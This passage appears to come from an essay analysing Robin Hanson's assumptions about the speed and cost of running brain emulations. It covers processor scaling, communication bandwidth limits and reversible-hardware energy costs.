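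A better reason to run ems fast is that there would be fewer of them to coordinate. Hanson's main answer is that fast ems have to be close together to talk easily, and space in the middle of a city is expensive. Critics reply that even a very fast em would have millions of others within range, as Henson's sphere suggests. But a worker usually needs particular colleagues, who may be on the other side of the city. Hanson adds that most tasks have to be done at a particular time, and that doing them much sooner earns little extra.

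Skills matter too, because a firm that translates a book into 256 languages needs 256 translators if each knows only one, however fast they run. An em could also run fast most of the time and slow down only to talk to someone far away. But Hanson expects hardware to be specialised for particular speeds, so the em would have to move to a different machine each time it changed speed.

None of these reasons is very strong, but when cost doesn't favour any speed, a small advantage can decide which speed ems choose. By the same logic, a small error in the assumption of proportional cost would change that choice. If cost per subjective second rose in proportion to speed to the power 0.1, a subjective second would cost twice as much at 1,000 times human speed as at human speed, and four times as much at a million times. Either difference would matter to ems whose wages barely cover their hardware.

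### Whether cost is proportional to speed

Some critics of the assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed point out that a processor uses more energy per operation when it runs faster, which is why data centre owners often run chips below their top speed. A thousandfold speedup would therefore cost much more than a thousand times as much, and only a few tasks would justify it. Stock traders already pay for private microwave links to save a few milliseconds, but hardly anyone else does.

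That isn't decisive, because an em's owner can also speed it up by adding more processors of the same kind. If each of a million processors simulates 100,000 neurons, ten million with the same clock rate could simulate 10,000 each and finish every step in a tenth of the time, as long as they don't spend longer exchanging data.

The other objection is that adding processors eventually stops making the em faster. Once every neuron has its own processor, the work can't be divided further, and the processors spend most of their time waiting for one another. Communication could become the bottleneck much sooner. Suppose every processor needs data from the whole brain at every step, all of it from one shared memory. Making the em *s* times faster takes *s* times as many processors, each reading the data *s* times as often, so the memory has to supply *s*² times as much data per second. A memory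 with ten times the bandwidth needed at speed 1 would limit the em to about three times that speed.

Defenders of proportional cost reply that signals in the brain travel slowly through the space between their start and their destination. An engineer could divide the brain into small cubes, each simulated by one processor that exchanges data only with its six neighbours. Long-distance signals would pass from cube to cube, as they pass through tissue.

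This helps a great deal but doesn't remove the problem. With *n* cubes, the surface of each shrinks as *n*^(−2/3), and so does the data that crosses it per subjective second. If the em's speed rises in proportion to *n*, the data that crosses it per calendar second grows as

*n* × *n*^(−2/3) = *n*^(1/3).

A thousandfold speedup would therefore need links with ten times the capacity, and a millionfold speedup would need 100 times. Each message would also have to arrive in a thousandth or a millionth of the time. Better links would make each processor more expensive, so the em's total cost would rise somewhat faster than its speed.

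Results from existing machines support the critics. The cortex simulation slowed down when it was spread from four processors to eight, and Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed on 26 chips. An em would have much more work to divide, but in both cases delays between chips limit the speed long before there is no work left to divide. With one core per neuron and no communication delays, a conventional machine would run at roughly 5,000 to 11,000 times human speed. Ordinary processors therefore could not reach a top cheap speed of a million times human speed, though this does not rule out Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times.

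A fast emulation can be expensive even if its cost rises only in proportion to its speed. At $8,000 per subjective hour, the price of the emulation on 20,000 H100s, a kilo-em would cost $8 million per calendar hour.

### Two ways to buy speed

One of Hanson's own results seems to contradict the claim that an em's cost is proportional to its speed. He expects ems to run on reversible hardware, where each operation uses more energy the faster the gates run, and where the cheapest arrangement spends half the budget on hardware and half on energy and cooling. A faster em should then cost more per subjective second.

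The two claims fit together once the speed of the mind is separated from the speed of its gates. Suppose that a mind needs *W* operations per subjective second and runs on *N* processors, each performing *g* operations per second. Its speed is

*s* = *Ng*/*W*.

In Hanson's cost formula, each operation costs *p*/*g* + *qg*, where *p* is the price of hardware and *q* the price of energy and cooling. The cost per subjective second is therefore

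*W*(*p*/*g* + *qg*).

This expression doesn't contain *N*, so an owner who adds processors and keeps the gates at their cheapest speed pays the same for each subjective second, with the budget still split in half. Speeding up the gates instead raises the cost of each subjective second. The table compares these two ways of making a mind ten times faster, starting from the cheapest gate speed.

| | Hardware cost | Energy and cooling cost | Total per calendar second | Cost per subjective second |
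|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many processors | 10× | 10× | 10× | 1× |
| Gates ten times as fast | 1× | 100× | 50.5× | 5.05× |

The one advantage of faster gates is that an em can use them at short notice, without moving to a larger machine. If an em doubles its gates' speed for the length of an argument, its bill per calendar second rises to 2.5 times the usual amount, so each subjective second costs only a quarter more. Very short bursts might be even cheaper, because the hardware can absorb some heat before the cooling has to carry it away.

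An em reaches its top cheap speed when extra processors no longer help. Beyond that, only faster gates can speed it up, and the cost per subjective second rises as the gates run faster than their cheapest speed. Hanson's estimate of a million times human speed relied on the fastest switches available. The cheapest gate speed on reversible hardware would be much lower, which would reduce that estimate. Vaire's first reversible test chip runs at 500 MHz, so 10,000 cycles take 20 microseconds. If that were the cheapest gate speed, Hanson's method would give a top cheap speed of 1,000 times human speed, the same as his typical speed.

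If processors became 100 times cheaper and energy did not, the top cheap speed would fall from 1,000 to 100, along with the cheapest gate speed. An em that stayed at 1,000 would then pay about five times the minimum for each subjective second, but only half as much as it did before processors became cheaper.
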